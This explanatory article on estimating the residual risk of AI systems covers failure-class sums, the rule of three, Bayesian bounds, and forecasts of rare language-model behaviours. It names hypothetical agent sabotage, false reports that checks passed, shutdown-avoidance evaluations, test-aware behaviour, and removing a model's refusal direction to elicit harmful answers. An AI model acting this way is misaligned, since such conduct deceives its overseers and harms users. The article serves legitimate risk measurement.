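# Estimating the risk that remains in AI systems when some kinds of failure are unknown

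## What is residual risk, and how is it divided into failure classes?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after every safeguard is in place. A car with good brakes, airbags and a careful driver still carries some. Engineers began estimating residual risk for nuclear reactors and aircraft in the mid-twentieth century, and regulators now want similar estimates from AI developers. The usual method is to list the ways a system can fail, multiply the probability of each failure by the size of its harm, and add the results. This method is hard to apply to AI systems because nobody can list every way they can fail, nobody has measured many of the probabilities, and some people deliberately search for failures.

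### What the term means

Quantitative work on risk often starts from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduces risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a table in which each row describes a scenario and gives its probability and a measure of its damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole table.

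Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the *Queen Elizabeth*, but passengers on the liner run far less risk because the ship is itself a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define residual risk in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards that is better known as Guide 51. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place. A product can be safe with some residual risk, as long as that risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts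 it in the given context. Contrary to everyday usage, "safe" in the guide means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, so the term does not cover hazards that nobody has recognised.

Definitions differ on whether residual risk includes unidentified risk. The IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* page, from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, lists several official definitions. Oil and gas producers limit the term to the "assessed risk" that remains with barriers in place. According to a note in the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27000, however, residual risk can contain unidentified risk. The information-security definition suits AI better because unforeseen failures are a large part of the concern. Quantitatively, residual risk in this broad sense is the expected harm that remains once all safeguards are in place, whether or not anyone foresaw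 how it would occur.

The EU's AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Under the Commission's *Article 9* text, providers of high-risk AI systems must bring the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Article gives no formula for either. Providers begin with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, and add those of foreseeable misuse. They add other risks later, using data they gather once the system is on the market, so the law addresses an unforeseen failure only after there is some evidence of it. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

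### The sum and its last term

To turn the answers to the three questions into a number, an analyst sorts possible failures into failure classes, choosing the boundaries between them. Each class is one entry in the assessment, with its own probability and its own impact, which is the size of the harm in money, lives or another stated unit. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that a scenario such as "pipe break" covers breaks of different sizes, so its single damage figure represents many possible amounts of damage. They also wanted the categories not to overlap, so that no event would be counted twice.

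For a system that performs $n$ tasks a month, the residual risk per month is then

$$R = n\,(p_1 I_1 + p_2 I_2 + \dots + p_N I_N) + n\,p_u I_u$$

where $p_i$ is the probability per task that a failure of class $i$ gets past the safeguards, and $I_i$ is the average impact when it does. The last term covers every unlisted class, meaning every failure class that nobody has written into the assessment. Its $p_u$ is the probability per task of a failure from any of them, and $I_u$ is their average impact.

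The extra term comes from a dispute about nuclear power. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of accident risk at nuclear plants, objected that any list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite, so they would never trust the result, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a row labelled "other" to the table. That row makes the list logically complete, and the analyst then has to estimate its probability. Analysts still often use the row, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* includes it for the same reason.

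For example, suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes, tests and changes software for its customers, completing 1,000,000 tasks a month. The company already limits the agent's permissions, filters its commands and keeps backups. The incident logs contain two kinds of failure that happened despite these safeguards. Data destruction happens in 2 of every 100,000 tasks and costs 10,000 dollars each time. Leaks of credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, happen in 1 of every 1,000,000 tasks and cost 500,000 dollars each. The company's assessors have also listed a failure they have never seen, in which the agent deliberately plants a flaw in a customer's code. That would be a case of misalignment, behaviour of an AI model that goes against what its developers intend.

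| Failure class | Probability per task | Failures a month | Impact of each, in dollars | Expected harm a month, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data destruction | 2 in 100,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Credential leak | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Deliberate sabotage of code | not measured | none seen | uncertain | open |
| Unlisted classes | | | | |

The two measured classes come to 700,000 dollars a month. The residual risk is at least that much, because the other rows can only add to it. Reporting that figure as the total would assume that the last two rows are zero, and nobody has evidence for that.

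Kaplan and Garrick would have disliked a single total even with every row filled. They thought the phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per task and a cost of 200 million dollars would add 200,000 dollars a month to the sum, as much as the deletions do, but it would happen about once every 83 years on average, and the company might not survive it. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The sum is the average damage that curve implies. It is useful for budgeting but describes the danger poorly when a few rare events cause most of the harm.

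### What anyone knows about each row

Data destruction is a listed failure class with a measured rate. It occurs about twenty times a month, or 240 times a year, which is enough to estimate both its frequency and its typical cost. Credential leaks also have a measured rate, but it is based on far fewer cases.

Sabotage is a listed class without a measured rate, and it is also an unobserved class because it has never happened. Since somebody has thought of it, the company can still test for it, ask experts how likely it is, and build a safeguard against it.

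The company cannot write a test for a failure that nobody has described, so the only direct evidence about unlisted classes is that no unfamiliar failure has turned up so far. Kaplan and Garrick treated that absence as evidence that could be used in Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new information. Statisticians also have other ways to bound the risk from unlisted classes. Once an unfamiliar failure turns up in the logs, the assessors list it as a separate class.

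Every row also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even when the rate is known exactly. If leaks occur independently and average one a month, about 37 percent of months will have none, another 37 percent will have one, and 26 percent will have two or more. The monthly cost therefore varies between nothing and a million dollars or more, even if the agent doesn't change. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the rate itself. Suppose the figure of one leak per million tasks comes from a single month of logs. An agent that averages three leaks a month would still have one or none in about a fifth of months, so the company cannot rule out a rate three times as high. More logs would reduce this uncertainty but not the variation from month to month.

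Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the engineers' name for the kind of analysis described here.) For the coding agent, uncertainty about the leak rate is parameter uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether leaks occur independently is model uncertainty, since that assumption would fail if one bad update made the agent leak in a thousand tasks in an afternoon. The blank row represents completeness uncertainty. To address completeness uncertainty, Drouin and colleagues rely partly on a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which suggests that they do not expect analysis alone to be enough.

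A probability for sabotage cannot be a frequency, because there are no events to count. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" only for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. To connect the two, they imagined someone about to draw one coupon from a basket of a thousand, numbered 1 to 1,000, and defined that person's confidence that the number will be 632 or lower as 0.632. Anyone can then put a number on their confidence in a one-time event by comparing it with their confidence in such a draw. An expert's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance should occur. Forecasters have scoring rules that measure how far an expert's probabilities are from what happens.

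### Lists that engineers can finish

Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of accidents they have never seen by breaking them down into smaller events they have seen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the two main tools, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. An event tree starts from a mishap and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard can hold or fail.

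Suppose the coding agent issues a destructive command in 1 task out of 1,000, the filter misses 1 such command in 10, and the backup fails in 1 case out of 5. Data is lost only if all three happen (an AND gate), so the engineer multiplies 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 to get 2 in 100,000, which matches the rate in the logs. An event tree uses the same rates but starts from the destructive command and follows what happens next. Of 1,000 destructive commands a month, the filter stops 900, backups repair the damage from 80 of the 100 that pass, and 20 end in lost data. An engineer could have predicted those 20 losses from separate tests of the agent, the filter and the backups, without having seen a lost dataset.

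The multiplication works only if the backup fails no more often after a missed command than at other times. This condition does not hold when there is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an agent that obtained an administrator's password could switch off the filter and delete the backups too. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend methods that model such links explicitly, because harm often comes from interactions among components, users and surroundings. An analyst can still add up expected harm across classes, since averages add whether or not the events are connected, but each probability and impact in the sum must already account for the links.

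All of this assumes that someone can name the accidents at the top of the trees and the parts at the bottom. That is a reasonable hope for a reactor, because people designed every pump and valve for a purpose and the plant does one job within known limits. According to Jackson and colleagues, the classical method rests on the assumption that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance.

Even so, the early lists were far from complete. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used sixty years of data to estimate how far short they fell. For the Space Shuttle, they calculated the risk with and without the lessons of its two fatal accidents. Just before the 25th flight, in which *Challenger* was destroyed, the model that included those lessons gave about five times the risk of the one that didn't.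 That factor is itself an estimate, since it compares two calculations. For nuclear reactors, predicted risk can be compared with actual accidents, though there have been few. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation, but by 2014 there had been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. Two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes that the study's analysts had left out.

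Engineers closed much of the gap by removing each unexpected cause of failure soon after it appeared. This typically halved the chance of losing a vehicle over about the first 40 flights of the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined. Design changes could undo some of the progress. When a workplace-safety directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, far more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 percent.

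### Why general-purpose AI is different

As Touzet and colleagues describe it, developers grow a large language model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data instead of designing its inner workings piece by piece, so they have no blueprint from which to work out how it might fail. For this reason, and because historical data are scarce, Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge. In the fault tree for the coding agent, an engineer can take apart the filter and the backups and test the pieces, but the branch where the agent chooses to delete a folder has no known pieces, only a rate observed under past conditions.

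The conditions are hard to specify. Designers who follow Guide 51 begin from the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most AI risk standards were written when AI systems were narrow. The abilities of a general-purpose system depend on the prompt, the tools it can use and the software around it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it. Catalogues of AI risks exist, but Jackson and colleagues note that the large one at MIT contains many overlapping entries, so an analyst who copied it into the sum would count some harms twice. They add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, in which case the incident logs are also incomplete.

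The coding agent does more tasks in an hour than the Shuttle made flights in thirty years, so the developer finds frequent failures quickly. Failures that happen once in a hundred million tasks take longer to appear, and the developer may well replace the model before they do. The new model could introduce new problems, as the change of foam could on the Shuttle.

Some researchers have tried to adapt the engineers' method. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of action and areas of impact one by one, whereas others start from scenarios that people already discuss. The assessors then report risk in bands and write down their assumptions. This systematic search should catch failures that a brainstorm would miss, but assessors can't show that nothing is missing.

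An incomplete list of failures is not by itself a reason to switch the agent off, because human programmers also delete databases and leak passwords in ways that nobody foresaw. Kaplan and Garrick answered critics of nuclear reactors with a similar argument, that any alternative would also have an incomplete list, so incompleteness could not favour one choice over another. This is only partly right, because companies have had decades to find out how human programmers fail and have no such record for a new kind of agent. There is therefore no reason to expect the risk from unlisted failures to be the same for both.

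## What does a clean test record prove?

The coding agent's table still has no figures for deliberate sabotage or the unlisted classes of failure. The company can test for both at once. Suppose its assessors give the agent 30,000 test tasks, check every result, and find no severe failures apart from the two kinds they have already measured. The agent may never fail severely in any other way, or it may do so too rarely for 30,000 tasks to show it. We can't tell which from these results, but they do limit how high the rate of other severe failures can plausibly be.

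### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that a task ends in some other severe failure. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessors look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

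$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the largest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at that level of confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the tests fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95 percent confidence.

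With 30,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent does a million tasks a month, so it could be causing up to 100 unseen failures in that time. If each costs 50,000 dollars on average, that is up to 5 million dollars a month, about seven times the 700,000 dollars from the two measured classes.

| Clean test tasks | Upper bound on the rate | Most failures a month | Most harm a month, in dollars |
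|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true harm may be close to zero. Doubling the number of clean tests only halves them, so the company needs about 214,000 clean tests before the limit for unseen failures drops to the level of the measured failures.

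The 95 percent means that if this agent's true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 tasks would expose at least one failure more than 95 times out of 100. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000, which can't be calculated without some belief about the agent before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two meanings are radically different, although people base decisions on both.

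The bound also covers only the failures that reviewers recognise. A flaw that the agent planted might look like ordinary code. If reviewers spot only half of these flaws, the bound on the rate of such flaws doubles to 2 in 10,000.

### Very low rates

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

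In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for rates like this. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need to test for three times as long without a failure to establish the rate with 95 percent confidence.

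Even if testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, reaching a reliability target can require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted an improvement trend to data from six programs. To reach the target for a ten-hour flight, the programmers would have had to remove between 9 and 58 bugs, and finding the last of them would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

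Littlewood and Strigini explain that the gains shrink because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. They report that after 40 failures in testing, a command-and-control system had run for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out is to run the program for a long time without seeing one.

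The best-known recent version of the argument concerns driverless cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe. This is the rule of three again (3 divided by the human rate). When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, about a fourteenth of that distance, and its yearly mileage was growing. It had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, but those are evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles real roads. If deaths occur during the test, it takes many more miles. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show that a fleet's death rate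 is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), who built BMW's first "eyes-off" system for driving in motorway traffic jams, call this problem the "Approval Trap". Their *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* proposes to escape it by testing parts instead of whole cars. In their example, three sensors of different types look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them see one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. From those counts, the engineers estimate that the car would fail to react about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

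This is the same multiplication as in the fault tree, and it also assumes that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could check this assumption for software, because joint failures are too rare to measure.

Testing is still useful at moderate failure rates. Bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000,000 takes 3 million clean tasks, which is three months of the coding agent's ordinary work, and many copies of an agent can run at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can measure very low failure rates in slow systems when the tests are quick. Checking the results may well cost more than running the tasks. Testing is much less practical for failures that are very rare and very damaging. Ruling out a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per task would take 3 billion clean tests, or 250 years of the agent's work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse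 of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but describes extreme reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Starting from a stated belief

Bayesian inference lets assessors use what they knew before the test, which the rule of three ignores. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When the tests contain no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors can rarely justify a complete one. Assessors who choose a prior for mathematical convenience add assumptions for which they have no evidence.

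Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, instead of a full prior distribution. They then consider every prior compatible with those beliefs and use the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on this approach, starts from the premise that a claim about safety is rarely certain.

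Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. The assessors need to show that the car causes no more deaths per mile than a human driver. Before road testing, they are 90 percent confident that the car has met its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. Their confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop.

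The worst prior compatible with this belief has only two points. It puts the 90 percent exactly on the engineering goal, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of

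$$e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

where $p$ is the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and $\epsilon$ is the goal, a hundredth of that. The odds need to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If the assessors start out only 10 percent confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

The same arithmetic applies to the coding agent. Suppose the company is initially 90 percent confident that other severe failures happen in at most 1 task in 100 million, and it wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1 million. It then needs about 755,000 clean tests instead of 3 million. If its initial confidence is only 10 percent, it needs 5.2 million. The company would also have to justify its initial confidence. The filter and the backups may be simple enough to support some confidence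 about lost data, but there is no equally simple safeguard against a planted flaw that reviewers cannot tell from an honest mistake.

No number of clean miles can establish that the car is better than its engineering goal, because the assessors stated no belief about failure rates below that goal. Failures also increase the mileage needed. With 43 deaths in the record, the RAND method needs about 5 billion miles to support its claim, and the conservative method needs 79 billion.

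Even an innocent-looking prior can strongly affect how much a clean test record proves. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software that must have about a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 jobs without failure. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 clean runs are enough. The paper then keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure rate, and takes the worst prior that agrees with those totals. The requirement rises to about 47,000 runs. The difference of about 42,000 runs comes from the uniform prior's assumption about how probability is spread within each range.

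When a system is updated, how much its old record still counts depends on how sure the assessors are that the new version is no worse. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to establish the claim, and the company then updates its software. Zhao and colleagues find that if the assessors are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessors' only belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months has to judge this each time.

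### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A clean test record counts every pass the same. Testers can learn more than pass or fail from a language model, because it generates its words partly at random and so can answer the same query differently each time. One query may produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, yet a tester who samples one answer to each will probably record two passes.

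Jones, Tong and colleagues use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers and counting those that show it. When the behaviour is one specific sentence, they can instead calculate its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

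Next they extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that the upper tails of many different distributions take one of a few shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They assume that in the tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

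$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives this score as $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$, where $a$ is negative. They then convert the score back into a probability.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, the worst of 100,000 once in 60, and the worst of a million once in 15. A developer who has seen no failures can therefore predict that some query will fail often.

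Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing 100,000 queries for each substance. Using two Claude models and their untuned base versions, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of about 50. With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to a factor of between 15 and 30. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

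The size of the error depended on the quantity forecast. For the fraction of queries above a fixed danger level, the tail method was off by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more. For the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries produces the harmful sentence, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20. That chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

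Most of these trials used one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic trial that drew at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many of these sets would lead it to choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

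An error of that size matters over a million tasks. If a forecast of 5 failures a month is wrong by a factor of 20, the true rate could be one failure every four months or 100 a month. The method also gives no confidence interval, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work. The rule of three gives a loose bound that holds whenever its assumptions do. The forecast is much more precise, but it also requires the straight line to continue beyond the data. The longest extrapolation in these trials was about a thousandfold, which is already the distance from 1,000 test tasks to a month of the coding agent's work.

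### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 answers to expect three harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this work in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To check that such small probabilities matter, they first put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, and complied at least once with 74 percent when it answered each request 10,000 times. Repeated sampling could also change which of two models looked safer.

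Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will comply with one request by making an unsafe copy of it. They find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and partly remove it, so that the copy complies far more often. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would comply. This method is importance sampling. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

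If the copy differs too much from the original, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues blend the two models, or let the copy write only the opening words before the original takes over, and search for the settings that give the most stable result. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to estimate them well. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If the unsafe copy seldom writes some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

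Angell and colleagues then had a different model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, and to a reworded version roughly once in five. The risk measured for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next person asks the same thing in other words.

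To forecast the risk from queries not yet seen, they split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30 percent as a test set and the rest to stand for real use. If a fraction $F$ of the test queries have a probability of harm at or below some danger level, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. With 1 percent of test queries above the level, 500 new queries have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The predictions matched the second group well, but this was an easy trial because nearly every request in that group had other rewordings of the same original request in the test set. The formula also gives zero risk, for any number of new queries, at danger levels that no test query has exceeded, so it cannot replace the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. Importance sampling complements that extrapolation by supplying the accurate probabilities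 it needs for individual queries with little computation.

### Are AI failures random at all?

All of these calculations treat failures as chance events. Some engineers object that software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out like a pump, and a bug will cause the same error whenever the same conditions occur. In their view, it makes no sense to speak of the probability that a program fails.

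Butler and Finelli accepted that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But a program receives varying inputs, and some of them trigger a bug, so errors still arrive at random. Because the coding agent's tasks also vary, its errors arrive at random too. A language model adds a second source of randomness, because its answers vary even when the query stays the same.

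The reply justifies using a probability, but the rule of three also requires independent tests, which the reply does not guarantee. Suppose the company made its 30,000 test tasks by rewording 100 original tasks 300 times each. If failure depends entirely on the original task, the company has effectively run only 100 tests, and its bound is 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The rewording experiment suggests that wording matters a great deal, at least for harmful requests, so the right bound probably lies between the two figures. Assessors should not simply assume the lower one. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change conservative estimates significantly.

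### When tests do not resemble use

The more serious objection is that the test tasks may differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini required representative test cases for any prediction. They argued that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and in 1993 nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They suggest drawing the tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people will use improved models in new ways and that attackers will adapt.

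A small gap in the tests can invalidate the bound. Suppose 1 percent of the agent's real tasks involve moving old databases to new systems, and none of the 30,000 test tasks did. The clean record bounds the failure rate on the other 99 percent of tasks, but it is compatible with any failure rate on database moves, even 100 percent. The strict upper bound is then about 10,000 failures a month instead of 100. Any confidence that database moves will fail less often than that has to rest on something other than these tests. Once someone notices the gap, closing it takes relatively few extra tests. If 3,000 tests of database moves alone came back clean, they would bound the failure rate on those moves at 1 in 1,000, which adds at most about 10 failures a month.

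Even if tests copied real tasks exactly, a clean record would not be enough evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample, which statisticians call the missing mass, also needs a separate estimate.

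## Can the probability of a kind of failure nobody has seen be estimated?

The 30,000 test tasks turned up no severe failures of a new kind, but suppose the reviewers noted 12 kinds of minor misbehaviour, such as editing files outside the task's folder or reporting that a check had passed when the agent never ran it. Six kinds appeared at least twice and six appeared only once. The company can use the number of kinds that appeared only once to estimate how often the agent will misbehave in ways the tests never showed.

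### Counting the kinds seen once

If the reviewers had checked the 30,000 tasks in random order, the last task would have shown a new kind of misbehaviour only if it was one of the six whose kind appeared just once. The chance of that was 6 in 30,000, or 1 in 5,000. The next task after the test is about as likely to show a new kind. In a month of 1,000,000 tasks, about 200 should therefore show a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in testing, though several of them may show the same new kind.

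The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of kinds not yet seen, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a task shows kind $i$. The kind stays unseen through $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

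$$E[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The kind appears exactly once with probability $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The expected number of one-off kinds, $f_1$, is the sum of these, and dividing it by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

That is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ tests rather than $n$, a negligible difference with 30,000 tests. The derivation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how likely each one is.

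Six is a small count, so the estimate is rough. If testers found 12 one-off kinds per round on average, they would still find six or fewer in about one round in 20. So the true figure could plausibly be as high as 400 tasks a month.

The estimate also depends on how the reviewers sort misbehaviour into kinds. Suppose they saw the agent edit files outside its folder eight times and counted this as one kind. If they split it by type of file, they might get five kinds seen once and one seen three times. The number of kinds seen only once would rise from 6 to 11, and the estimate from 200 tasks a month to about 370, although the agent had not changed. Both estimates are right, because more misbehaviour counts as new when the kinds are narrower. The company should therefore settle its sorting rules before looking at the results, and should not compare estimates based on different rules.

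### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers have the same problem on a larger scale. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. If none does, the tester wants to know how likely a crash still is. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this with a method from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest can estimate what share of the forest's insects belong to species they have not caught.

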